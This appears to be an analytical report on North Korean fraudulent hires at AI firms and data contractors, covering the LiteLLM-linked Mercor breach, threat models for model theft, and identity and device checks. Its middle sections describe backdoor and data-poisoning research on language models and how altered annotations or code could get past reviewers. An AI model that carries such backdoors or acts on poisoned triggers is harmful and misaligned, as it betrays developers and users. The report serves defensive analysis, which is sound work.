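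LiteLLM's developers suspected that someone had taken over a user's account on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and used it to distribute malicious code, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*. The altered versions searched each computer for credentials, including cloud keys and database passwords, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. Developers download LiteLLM millions of times a day, so the code could spread widely even though it was removed within hours of its discovery. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). The security training organisation SANS (2026) calls Mercor the first victim of the campaign to come forward officially.

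Lapsus$, an extortion gang, later claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes from Mercor. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page published by a law firm, gives a breakdown from a complaint against Mercor:

| Data allegedly taken | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Candidates' records, including résumés and Social Security numbers | 211 gigabytes |
| Interview recordings and identity documents | 3 terabytes |
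| Source code and internal systems data | 939 gigabytes |

These amounts add up to about 4.15 terabytes, which is close to Lapsus$'s total. The match doesn't confirm that total, because the complaint took its figures from public reporting, and SANS traces the 939 gigabytes of source code to the gang's own claim. The complaint names TeamPCP, the group linked to the altered LiteLLM code, as the group that claimed responsibility, but Nolan and The Record report that Lapsus$ claimed the Mercor data. The two groups may have worked together.

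If the breakdown is right, more than three-quarters of the data concerned people who had applied to Mercor or worked through it. The clients may still have lost a lot, because video takes up a lot of space, while the grading rules for every project could fit in a fraction of a gigabyte.

Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of Mercor's AI systems talking to contractors. Futurism concludes from such samples that the theft very likely exposed sensitive information about Mercor's clients. Nolan describes the exposure of clients' datasets and secret projects as unconfirmed. The samples are fairly good evidence that the attackers got into Mercor's internal systems, but not of how much the attackers took.

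Mercor (2026) announced on 25 June that its investigation was complete and confirmed the LiteLLM attack as the cause. According to Teiss, the company said that:

- only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected
- it had no evidence of anyone using that information fraudulently
- the effect on customers' data was limited, because many customers use their own platforms
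- no employee data was affected.

Mercor has an interest in describing the damage as small, particularly while it faces lawsuits, and "very limited" could still mean a lot of people, since one per cent of five million is 50,000. Mercor offered affected experts free credit monitoring in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026).

By 23 April, contractors had filed at least seven proposed class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The contractors allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor disputes the claims. If the attackers did get the screenshots, some may show clients' tasks. The monitoring, meant to keep workers honest and protect clients' material, would then have created another copy of that material.

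Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated the breach and later ended it, saying the decision was part of its security review. OpenAI was reviewing its own work with Mercor in April, according to Forbes, but seems to have stayed. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still lists OpenAI as a customer in July, along with Anthropic and Google. Mercor was then discussing a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October figure. The talks were at an early stage, but investors apparently didn't expect the breach to drive most clients away.

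The breach is an imperfect guide to what a fraudulent hire could learn. Attackers with stolen credentials could probably reach much more than a gig worker can, though an engineer on Mercor's own staff might have some of the same credentials. But a gig worker who logs in to a client's own platform can see tasks that the attackers couldn't have taken from Mercor, because they were never stored there.

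### How bad data could change a model

Data poisoning means changing training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a chosen way. Many experiments use a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Ordinary testing could miss a backdoor, so the lack of public reports of poisoning by North Korean workers is rather weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The former Mercor employees described the suspected operatives' code as excellent, which gives no sign of sabotage, but a careful saboteur would also produce good work most of the time.

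Developers usually train a chatbot in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers. In preference training, people choose the better of two answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Annotators contribute mainly to the last two stages. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that a malicious annotator could write a harmful answer for fine-tuning or deliberately choose the worse answer in a comparison.

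By 2023, researchers had shown that an attacker could poison either fine-tuning examples or human preference data. Wan and colleagues used as few as 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to make a model treat chosen words as negative, and Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor through poisoned human preferences. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and notes that researchers often reported only the percentage of data they had poisoned. This left open whether an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data or only a fixed number of examples. Poisoning becomes harder as the training set grows only if the attacker needs a fixed percentage.

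### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues, who include researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set, trying to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

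One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

Annotators don't usually contribute to pretraining on web text, so a smaller experiment in the same study is more relevant to them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model.

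This suggests that a data contractor couldn't make the work of a few dishonest workers harmless by hiring thousands more honest ones. But the experiment assumed that the attacker could write the poisoned examples freely and get all of them into the training set. An annotator works on assigned tasks, and somebody may check the answers. Souly and colleagues mention that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but say the practical feasibility of such an attack is "less well studied".

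The study also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic fine-tuning and safety training. In one experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the researchers continued training on clean data. More complicated behaviour might need more examples, and laboratories' best models are probably far larger than 13 billion parameters.

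### What the 2026 results add

The newest experiment tests whether a backdoor survives later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. They poisoned 0.1% of this data to plant a backdoor meant to make a model run an attacker's command. They then used clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and practice on command-line tasks, which turned the models into agents that can carry out actions on a computer.

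The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted the request as a success if the agent ran the command at least once. With one type of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent did so on 92.7% of requests and the smallest agent on 13.1%. With another type, the figures were 10.5% and 2.1%. Agents trained without poisoned data never produced the command.

A dose of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents, more than any group of gig workers is likely to write by hand. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the weaker trigger, and the largest agent produced the command on 1.4% of requests. They ran that test only once, so the exact rate isn't reliable.

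Hu and colleagues assume that the data used after pretraining is clean, so their experiment doesn't test a dishonest annotator. It does weaken the argument that later training by honest workers would remove whatever was planted earlier. The largest model they tested was small by current standards, and the backdoor always produced the same kind of command. They leave open whether an attacker could plant subtler behaviour as durably, such as writing code with hidden weaknesses suited to each project.

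The evidence on preference training is less alarming. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites several experiments in which attacks using poisoned preferences succeeded, but also a 2025 proof that an attacker who injects data may need a large poisoned set to mislead the model. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), preference labels affect a model less directly and less predictably than the numerical rewards used in other kinds of training.

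Honest annotators disagree and make mistakes, so developers already have to train on imperfect labels. A few dishonest choices may therefore have little effect, but they may also be hard to tell apart from ordinary errors. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* shows that some known attacks can achieve the same effect with fewer changed labels, so estimates based on the original attacks may overstate how many labels an attacker must change.

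### When several workers judge the same item

Contractors can protect simple judgements by giving each item to several people and using the majority answer. Suppose three independent workers judge every item and one group secretly controls 5% of the accounts. If the platform assigns workers at random, the chance that the group has at least two of the three is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7%. On a project with 10,000 items, the group would control the result on about 73. If only one worker judged each item, it would control 500.

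| Share of accounts the group controls | One worker per item | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 16% |

The group's influence depends on its share of the people eligible for a task, which can be very different from its share of the whole platform. About 30,000 people work through Mercor each week, so 5% would be 1,500 accounts, far more than anyone has alleged. But on a project with 40 programmers, 12 accounts would be 30%, and the group would have a majority on more than a fifth of the items. North Korean workers would also probably be concentrated on coding projects like this.

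Majority voting doesn't help when experts write original answers, because three experts would write three different answers. At the $45 an hour that Mercor advertised to one worker, a two-hour task costs $90, so having two more experts do each of 10,000 tasks would add $1.8 million. Having a second expert spend half an hour reviewing each answer would add only $225,000.

If the group wrote 500 of the 10,000 answers and the platform chose reviewers at random, the group's other accounts would review about 25 of them and honest reviewers would see the other 475. If the group altered all 500 and honest reviewers recognised 80% of the altered answers they saw, they would catch 380 and the other 120 would get through. The contractor could trace the 380 to a small number of accounts, so it would probably remove the group soon.

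If the changes were subtle enough that reviewers caught only 5%, about 476 would get through. Such changes are especially hard to catch in code, because automated tests can confirm that a program gives the right results but can easily miss a weakness its author put there on purpose.

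## Would North Korea use the access for more than wages?

Most North Korean IT workers who got a job at an AI developer would probably try to keep earning the salary and leave the models alone. But some have taken code from other employers, usually to demand money for it, and the state could order a worker to do more. Whether the state would give that order depends partly on what it could do with a stolen model or a laboratory's training methods.

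### The case for wages

*Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* (2026), a joint study by the security company Flare and IBM's X-Force researchers, gives the most detailed view of the teams' daily work. It draws on timesheets, task lists, internal messages and records of what workers typed into Google Translate. The timesheets log working time to the second and rank people by average hours. They have entries for bids on freelance jobs and for messages, but the study describes none for documents collected.

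A worker who bids for freelance projects often wins only about ten a month, at $200 to $1,000 each, so even a good month would barely meet the $10,000 quota in the Missouri case. A full-time job pays more reliably. Workers who got one spent weeks or months translating tasks, asking ChatGPT how to do them and submitting the code. Managers often then began to complain about the quality, and the workers moved on to other jobs and personas.

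Flare calls revenue the workers' "overriding motivation". It keeps its sources secret, so outsiders can't check whether these teams are typical, but the timesheets are good evidence of what these managers rewarded. Conant and Tilley of Okta also think wages are the main aim and describe theft and extortion as occasional. Their evidence is weaker on this point because it mostly concerns first interviews, and they say they are less confident about what happened later.

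Some workers have behaved in ways that would make little sense for a spy. The operators whom Recorded Future watched prioritised interviews for new jobs over meetings at their current ones, and managers criticised them for their absences. When one employer locked a laptop, the operator told the facilitator to try reinstalling the operating system so that they could sell the machine. A spy would want to attend the meetings and wouldn't risk wiping the laptop for the small amount it would sell for.

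Known thefts are also rare compared with known placements, though nobody appears to have published a rate. Recorded Future's ten or more placements are too few to estimate one. Even if none of the ten had involved theft, the true rate could still be one in five, since at that rate there is an 11% chance of seeing no theft in ten cases. Screen recording also leaves little evidence for employers to find, and the workers who get caught are probably the less careful ones.

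The worker's own incentives are easier to assess. Suppose a worker earns $10,000 a month and expects to keep the job for another six months. Threatening the employer would put $60,000 at risk. If one victim in ten paid, the average payment would have to exceed $600,000 for extortion to be worth more than the job. After dismissal, the worker has no wages left to lose, so even a small chance of payment may seem worth taking.

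### What the workers have done with their access

Extortion is the best-supported use of the access beyond wages. The FBI said in January 2025 that it had seen North Korean workers copy proprietary data and code and hold them for ransom, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean IT Workers Holding Data Hostage for Extortion, FBI Warns*. The workers copied code repositories to their own profiles and personal cloud accounts. Some published the material when the victim refused to pay. The FBI described several cases but did not say how many there were or name the victims.

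The security company Secureworks described a contractor who took data almost immediately after starting work in mid-2024. The ransom demand came after the employment ended. A worker may therefore collect material early in case of dismissal, without planning to use it while the wages continue. TechRadar's *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry* describes a simpler threat, in which exposed workers demand money for not revealing who they are. Even if no files are missing, the employer then has to worry about being embarrassed for hiring someone from a sanctioned country.

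Recorded Future found strong evidence that the North Korean operators recorded all their video calls, including an employer's internal meetings. Their purpose is a guess. The recordings could be for spying, but they would also help a worker with poor English replay instructions, or help several people share one job. Recorded Future says it "cannot rule out" that workers at AI, financial technology and IT companies are sending data or source code to the state. ITPro's *‘The scale of PurpleDelta’s operation is easy to miss’* goes too far when it reports this theft as something the researchers established.

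Michael Barnhart, who investigates these workers at DTEX, makes a stronger claim. In *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market*, he told Axios that workers have been "stealing intellectual property and then working on the projects themselves". His teams have also seen them increasingly studying AI technologies, drone manufacturing and other defence work. Barnhart may well have seen such thefts, but the article gives no example of a stolen project or of what North Korea built from it. The workers could also be studying AI just to prepare for AI job interviews.

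The files taken from the California defence contractor are better documented, in prosecutors' papers, and would be more obviously useful to an army than to a criminal. But the public record doesn't show that they reached a North Korean weapons programme.

### Links to weapons and intelligence bodies

Flare found that workers used an internal website called the "RB Site" to register machines and download software. It judges with moderate confidence that RB stands for Korea Ryonbong General Corporation, which the United States has sanctioned over weapons procurement. Ryonbong belongs to the Munitions Industry Department. Other teams reportedly work for the defence ministry, the ruling party's science department or the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency.

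This link would matter less than it seems. A weapons body needs foreign money as much as any other part of the state, and may run programmers to earn it, just as another ministry runs restaurants abroad. Flare couldn't tell whether the teams coordinate across departments at a high level. If they don't, an engineer working for one department might never hear that another wanted AI code.

The links to hacking groups are more worrying because those groups know how to use a login. DTEX told Axios that the most advanced teams often coordinate with APT 45, a government hacking group. In January, Recorded Future (2026) reported several overlaps between IT workers and PurpleBravo, a group that infects job applicants with malware, and said some people may work in both. PurpleBravo's 20 potential victim organisations came from several industries, including AI. Both companies are interpreting their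 own data, and Recorded Future presents the shared membership only as a possibility. If one person does both jobs, an employer's password could reach a hacker without any formal arrangement between government departments.

Cryptocurrency companies offer a precedent. Axios reports that the Lazarus Group, which typically leads the state's cryptocurrency thefts, has positioned insiders in them. A single theft in that industry can bring in far more than a salary. The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* describes the recent theft of $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance, which the FBI blames on a North Korean group. About $2.8 billion was later frozen, and the remaining sum of roughly $3.6 billion is about four and a half times the US Treasury's estimate of what all the IT workers earned in 2024.

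An AI developer usually has nothing that a thief can spend quickly, so North Korea would give up a worker's wages there only if it had some use for the code or model weights.

### North Korea's own AI work

North Korea has a real AI programme, but a small one by international standards. The government set up an AI research institute in 2013 and later moved it into the Ministry of Information Industry, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) counts 161 international publications from North Korea between 2017 and 2023 that potentially involved AI, against about 860,000 from China, and ranks North Korea 145th of 160 countries. The count leaves out domestic journals and any secret work, so it probably understates what North Korean researchers can do.

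The clearest sign of the programme's current level is a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom, which Kim Il Sung University and a smartphone company showed at an exhibition in Pyongyang in October 2026. It answers questions about science and technology in Korean and English. New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* considers it most likely that the developers adapted an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* says it is unclear whether they trained a model or adapted one. A banner at the exhibition called the chatbot "our style", a phrase that usually means North Koreans developed something themselves, but the banner isn't proof that they trained the model.

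North Korea doesn't seem to be trying to match the leading laboratories. NK Insider's *North Korea isn’t building the next ChatGPT. It’s building something else* argues that the country treats AI as a tool for national development. Its leader, Kim Jong Un, said in autumn 2025 that AI and unmanned systems would be a central pillar of military modernisation, according to The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes*. A drone needs a small model that runs on cheap hardware, so a start-up's code for recognising vehicles might help drone designers more than a laboratory's large chatbot would.

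The intelligence services may have their own AI researchers. In March 2025, Daily NK's *N Korea ramps up cyber offensive* reported that Kim had ordered the Reconnaissance General Bureau to create Research Center 227. The centre would recruit about 90 computer experts to develop hacking programs, AI tools for stealing information, and automated systems for collecting and analysing it. They would work in Pyongyang and respond around the clock to information from hacking groups abroad.

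All of this comes from one unnamed source inside North Korea. Axios later listed the centre among the participants in the IT worker scheme, but didn't say how it knew. Daily NK's source described the recruits as researchers at home, separate from the people who carry out operations abroad. But if the account is right, the centre would have an obvious use for a worker who could copy an AI developer's code for automated software agents.

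### Could it run stolen weights?

Running a large model takes much less computing power than training one, but the machine has to keep the weights in memory. The 1.05-terabyte model used earlier to work out transfer times would need the following number of chips just to hold it:

| Memory on each chip | Full file, 1.05 terabytes | Rounded to half the size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 gigabytes (older gaming card) | 132 | 66 |
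| 24 gigabytes (high-end gaming card) | 44 | 22 |
| 80 gigabytes (data-centre chip) | 14 | 7 |

The chips also need fast connections to one another and some memory for the calculations. A server with eight of the data-centre chips could hold the smaller version. A room full of old gaming cards could hold it too, but would spend much of its time passing data between machines.

The little that is known about North Korea's hardware suggests that it uses gaming cards. A South Korean security institute found that North Korean researchers had used Nvidia GeForce cards in recent studies of face recognition, object tracking and voice synthesis, according to Particle.news' *South Korean Report*. The summary calls the card the "RTX 2700", probably a mistake for the RTX 2070, which has eight gigabytes of memory. However, academic papers don't show what the military owns. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles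 high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) describes large imports of electronics for hacking and AI development. North Korea also smuggles weapons parts, so eight data-centre chips would be a small shipment by comparison.

An ordinary server with enough memory could also run the model, though slowly. A server that reads 200 gigabytes a second from memory would produce about one token every five seconds if the model used all its weights for each token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. If this model used one-twentieth, the same server would produce nearly four tokens a second, which is slow but usable for one person.

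North Korea could therefore probably run a stolen model for a few specialist teams. Offering it to thousands of users would be much harder, and New Atlas reports 38 North's view that the lack of large data centres could hold back the most advanced models. North Korea might also rent computers abroad. Data Center Dynamics' *Think tank warns North Korea could use public cloud providers* relays a warning that shell companies could get access to cloud services, though the think tank doesn't accuse any provider of having such a customer. A fraudulent hire at an AI developer might also be able to run jobs on chips the employer rents, which could be more useful to a country short of hardware than the employer's code.

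### Running the model

Stealing a model would make sense for North Korea only if it were more useful than the models the country can already get. The hacking group Kimsuky, which works for North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau, has software for running AI models on its own machines, according to 24 Kanal's *Хакеры из Северной Кореи автоматизировали свои атаки с помощью ИИ*, which summarises research by the South Korean security company Genians. The group also has tools that let a model search stolen documents before answering. Because the models run locally, their developers can't cut the group off.

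Open-weight models already give Kimsuky privacy and freedom from account bans. North Korean workers also use closed models through ordinary accounts, and since they can get jobs under false names, they can presumably buy subscriptions the same way. A stolen closed model would offer the advantages of both. Its users could train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and its developer wouldn't see what they asked.

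The extra ability lasts only until open-weight models catch up. If that took six months from the closed model's release, and a worker spent the first 74 days copying the weights, about three and a half months of advantage would remain. Under the one-gigabyte daily limit discussed earlier, the stolen model would be out of date before the copying finished. A worker who could copy an unreleased model would gain more time.

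A few months could still be valuable to hackers. If a better model had increased the net proceeds of the Binance theft by 5%, the gain would have been $180 million, as much as 1,500 IT workers would earn in a year at the Missouri quota. The 5% is invented, and nobody has shown that a stolen model would have helped. But a gain that large would justify losing many salaries, so the state has a plausible reason to want a laboratory's best weights if a worker could reach them.

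Few fraudulent hires could steal a large AI developer's model. A small AI company is a much easier target, but its model may be an open-weight one with some extra training. North Korea can already download the original for free, so the theft would provide only the results of that extra training.

### Demanding a ransom

Extortion requires no special hardware, and North Korean workers have already done it. The ransom depends on how much the owner fears publication, so even material that North Korea couldn't use itself might be worth something. Workers could threaten to publish training code, unreleased product plans or customers' conversations.

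Open-weight models reduce some of these threats. A company that has already published its weights has little to lose if someone leaks them, and a start-up that relies on a free model would mainly fear for its code and customer data. A threat to publish a closed laboratory's best weights would be far more serious, but the laboratory couldn't check that the thief had deleted every copy after payment, and paying might breach sanctions. A North Korean worker would probably have a better chance of getting a modest sum from a start-up than a very large one from a well-known laboratory.

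### Selling to another state

Selling what it had stolen would suit North Korea if it lacked the chips to use it. Russia is one possible customer. The two countries' partnership treaty covers cooperation in science and technology, including AI, according to CSIS's *Deterrence Under Pressure*. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that the director of Kim Il Sung University's AI institute has said North Korea sends students, interns and researchers to Russia and other countries, but that sanctions create significant obstacles. North Korea could barter stolen code for training or hardware.

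Chinese companies such as Alibaba already publish capable models, so Chinese buyers would have little reason to pay for weights that were only slightly better. They might pay more for a laboratory's latest training methods, which China has more chips and engineers to use than North Korea does.

Stolen training methods and model weights are hard to sell. A buyer who reads a training method before paying no longer needs to pay for it. Weights are easier to demonstrate, since the buyer can send questions and look at the answers, but the seller could be forwarding the questions to an ordinary customer account at the developer. There doesn't appear to be a public case of North Korea selling AI weights or training code to another government, and such sales are the most speculative of the three uses.

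### Telling a spy from a wage earner

The same worker could start out earning wages and receive other orders later, so the reason for the original application isn't decisive. Several kinds of behaviour would be more informative:

- A worker stays in a low-paid job with unusually good access and turns down better-paid work. Someone with a quota would normally leave a $5,000-a-month job on a model-storage team for a $10,000 job building websites.
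- The worker asks to move closer to training systems or model storage, even though the new job brings no more money.
- Copying begins while the job is secure, covers particular technical subjects, and never leads to a ransom demand. Early copying alone isn't enough, as the Secureworks case ended in ordinary extortion.
- Someone uses the worker's login from machines that investigators have already tied to a hacking group, or the intruders keep their access after the worker has left.
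- A North Korean drone, chatbot or hacking tool turns out to contain distinctive code from a company where a worker had a job.

Researchers could test some of these explanations with a fake company. According to Critical Start's *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers*, researchers from BCA LTD, NorthScan and ANY.RUN spent months posing as a cryptocurrency start-up, hired suspected North Korean operatives and watched how they used their access. A fake AI start-up could give such workers a routine programming job and leave what looked like model weights and training notes within reach. If the workers ignored the files for months while collecting their pay, that would support the wage explanation. If they copied the files in the first week, the researchers would still have to wait to see whether a ransom demand followed.

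## Which checks would catch a fraudulent hire at an AI firm?

When hiring, an employer can't tell whether an impostor wants wages or code, so it has to look for the false identity. The usual checks each catch some impostors, and a company that used all of them would probably stop most. The hardest case to catch is one where a real person lends their name and face and turns up whenever the employer asks, while a North Korean IT worker does the job.

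Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how many impostors get past each check. Most of the evidence comes from workers who passed the early checks and gave themselves away later. This makes the early checks look worse than they are, because companies rarely describe the applicants they rejected over a bad document.

### Documents and faces

A remote applicant usually photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie. Software checks whether the document is genuine, whether the two faces match and whether a live person is in front of the camera. The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products for all three tasks.

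The document results were poor, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The Department of Homeland Security tested seven systems on documents from Maryland and California and on fakes that its investigators helped supply. Only one system met the goal for rejecting fakes. Another accepted just under 5.7% of them, which met the minimum standard. The system that wrongly rejected the fewest genuine documents, 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of the fakes.

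A team with many fake personas can keep trying. If each persona has a 5.7% chance of acceptance and the attempts are independent, there is a 69% chance that at least one of 20 will get through.

Face matching worked better. Five of 16 systems met all the department's goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But the median system's error rate was 11 times higher when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner, and a careful team would choose identities with that similarity.

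Matching a selfie to a document catches someone using an unaltered stolen licence, but not a worker who has replaced the photo on the licence with their own. Huntress' *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* describes such a case from August 2026 at a financial services company. The numbers on the documents were valid and probably belonged to a real person, whose online police mugshot showed a different face. The cell that Nisos investigated used state websites to obtain driving licences that were probably real, then digitally changed the photos and checked that the barcodes still scanned.

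Comparing applicants can reveal signs of fraud that individual checks miss. In February 2026, an Australian employer asked Huntress about three workers who claimed to be Chinese. Two of them had supplied sets of documents that each looked legitimate at first glance. But their passports were issued one day apart and photographed eight minutes apart with the same model of iPhone, and their electricity bills contained the same odd typing errors and links to an Arizona power company.

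An altered photo would also fail if the employer could compare it with the issuing authority's own record. Okta recommends mobile driving licences, which the issuer digitally signs so that software can detect changes. None of this catches a person who lends their identity, because the document is real and shows their own face.

### Background checks and references

Background checks catch invented people but miss borrowed identities, such as "Andrew M." in the Nashville case. Before hiring a North Korean worker in 2024, the security company KnowBe4 held four video interviews, ran a background check and confirmed that the person matched the photo on the application, according to Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024). It also verified references. The worker was hired as a software engineer on its internal AI team, its chief executive writes in Sjouwerman (2024), *How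 a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*. He says the worker gained no illegal access and took no data.

References fail when the referees belong to the scheme, as they did in the Nisos case. They can also fail when the referee is honest but the applicant is using someone else's identity. Okta describes a persona, "JJ", who presented a real engineer's LinkedIn profile as his own and changed his name to match. If a recruiter asked, the engineer's former employer would truthfully confirm that someone of that name had worked there. Okta recommends phoning the former employer's main switchboard and asking about something that isn't public, such as the name of the person's last manager.

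Another persona, "EM", used the identity of a man who had posted a photo of himself holding his identity document. EM's programming history appeared to go back to 2011, but the account holder created the earliest project in December 2024. A recruiter could have checked the creation date in a few minutes. Okta is highly confident that at least one employer hired EM, because the employer welcomed its new colleague on LinkedIn with a photo that looked AI-generated.

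EM had hundreds of interviews, heavily weighted towards AI-related roles and organisations. This pattern looks more like a deliberate choice of sector than anything in Okta's wider count of interviews, though EM also approached airlines, internet providers and defence contractors. Okta doesn't say whether the employer that hired EM was an AI company.

### Interviews

Video interviews catch crude deepfakes and people who know nothing about where they claim to live. The FBI suggests asking candidates to point the camera out of a window, answer questions about the area and wave a hand in front of their face, which may make AI-generated video malfunction. These tests cost almost nothing, but the FBI gives no success rates, and better video software could make the hand test useless.

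The security company Exabeam hired a North Korean worker in the summer of 2025 after he did very well in a technical interview and test. The hiring team suspected he was using AI but made an offer anyway, according to TechTarget's *How AI caught a malicious North Korean insider at Exabeam*. Suspected AI use is weak evidence of a false identity, since many honest candidates use the same tools. Exabeam's security staff now recommend changing a technical problem halfway through the candidate's answer, or asking an unexpected question, such as how the candidate would build a bridge. They also suggest using an external webcam to show the candidate's desk and monitors.

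Conant and Tilley of Okta estimate that at most 10% of the North Korean candidates in their sample reached a follow-up interview. Employers reject most honest candidates too, so this doesn't show that interviewers detected the rest.

An in-person interview stops a worker abroad who has nobody to send in their place. *Face-to-face interviews urged amid threat of North Korean posers* (Tilo, 2026) reports calls for such interviews after a North Korean with a remote job blackmailed a large firm. But facilitators have attended meetings and even given fingerprints on behalf of these workers. Flare's *Code Names, Fake Personas, and Iranian Recruits* describes documents showing that North Korean applications reached the fingerprinting stage at major telecommunications and defence companies.

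The FBI advises employers to keep images from the interview and compare them with whoever appears at later meetings. This should catch a stand-in who disappears after the offer. But in one arrangement that Nisos found, the images would always match, because an American remained the visible employee while an operative did the work. The two probably split the pay equally.

To catch that pair, the interviewer has to watch the person work. A candidate could spend two hours in a company office, without a phone, fixing a program on a company computer and then explain the changes. A lender who could pass that test would have much less reason to give half the salary to someone else.

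### Handing over the laptop

The FBI advises employers to send a laptop only to the address on the worker's identity documents, ask for more proof if the worker wants it sent elsewhere, and give no access until the background check is complete. The Nisos cell systematically asked for equipment to be sent to addresses that differed from its personas' listed homes, so the address rule would have given employers reason to question many of them. Exabeam's hire had his laptop sent to an address in Austin, Texas. The company gave that address to the FBI and saw about a week later that the bureau had closed a laptop farm in the area.

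Requiring workers to collect their laptops in person is stricter, because someone who resembles the photo on the ID document has to show up. A facilitator with 40 laptops would need a different matching person for nearly every one. Okta recommends in-person collection for jobs with elevated access and considers the cost small compared with the risk, but nobody seems to have tested how many impostors it stops.

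It also can't control where the laptop goes next. In the first of Huntress's August cases, the laptop had probably arrived by 27 July. On 31 July it spent many hours connected to a travel router, so someone may have been moving it again. It then joined a home wireless network, and less than four and a half hours later someone plugged in a PiKVM, a type of remote-control device used in laptop farms.

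### Watching the device and its location

Device monitoring has the best record in the published cases, partly because each day brings another chance to detect the fraud. At Exabeam, the new hire's username matched an entry on a list of known threats the first time he logged in. Security staff isolated his laptop from the rest of the network and watched for five hours while he installed remote-control software and tried to take company data.

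Exabeam, which sells monitoring software, says its AI tool did a three-to-four-hour investigation in seconds. But the first alert came from a list that already linked the username to North Korea, so a new username would not have triggered it. The later alerts, including one for a connection to an outside VPN, might still have exposed the hire, though Exabeam's security chief said each could have looked like noise alone.

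Huntress tested a more general method after finding the PiKVM in early August. It searched other customers' computers for the same device and for a video capture card that appears as a webcam. It found another suspected North Korean worker, whom a different company had hired 13 days earlier. Windows records when someone connects such hardware, so the search works even when there is no unapproved program to block. Huntress doesn't say how many computers it searched or how many honest owners of these devices it found, and a careful operator could probably change the name the device reports.

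Location evidence is weaker. At the Australian employer, the three workers' activity peaked at midnight UTC, which is 9 a.m. in North Korea but also within business hours in Australia and China. The 110-millisecond delay that exposed Amazon's contractor would shrink if a subcontractor in the United States took over the keyboard. Monitoring could also miss a lender who sits at the laptop and copies in code that the North Korean worker sends to a private phone.

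Some signs of a fraudulent hire become convincing only when departments share what they know. *North Korea's best exploit is your org chart* (Kim, 2026) lists a laptop sent to the wrong address, a camera that never works, a new payment account soon after hiring, and logins at odd hours. The recruiter, the manager, the payroll clerk and the security team may each know about only one of these.

### Checking identity again after hiring

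Repeated selfie checks are well suited to catching account renting, because the account's owner has to be available for every check. If the checks come at random times and the owner can respond in time to half of them, the chance of passing five in a row is about 3%.

That calculation assumes the renter can't fool the software. The US government also tested liveness detection, which tries to tell a live face from a photo, mask or recording. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, only one of 12 passive systems, which ask the user to do nothing special, met the minimum standard for stopping fakes, and it let through 1.7% of them. Three of the six active systems met the standard. These tests used fakes presented to a camera, whereas a capture card like the one Huntress found can feed video straight into the computer.

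Repeating a check also makes it more likely that an honest worker will be wrongly rejected. One of the better active systems wrongly rejected 4.8% of genuine attempts. With monthly checks, an honest worker would have about a 45% chance of at least one wrongful rejection in a year, if the errors were independent. The best passive system wrongly rejected under 0.5%, which would bring the yearly chance below 6%. With either system, platforms would have to let people try again and reach a human reviewer.

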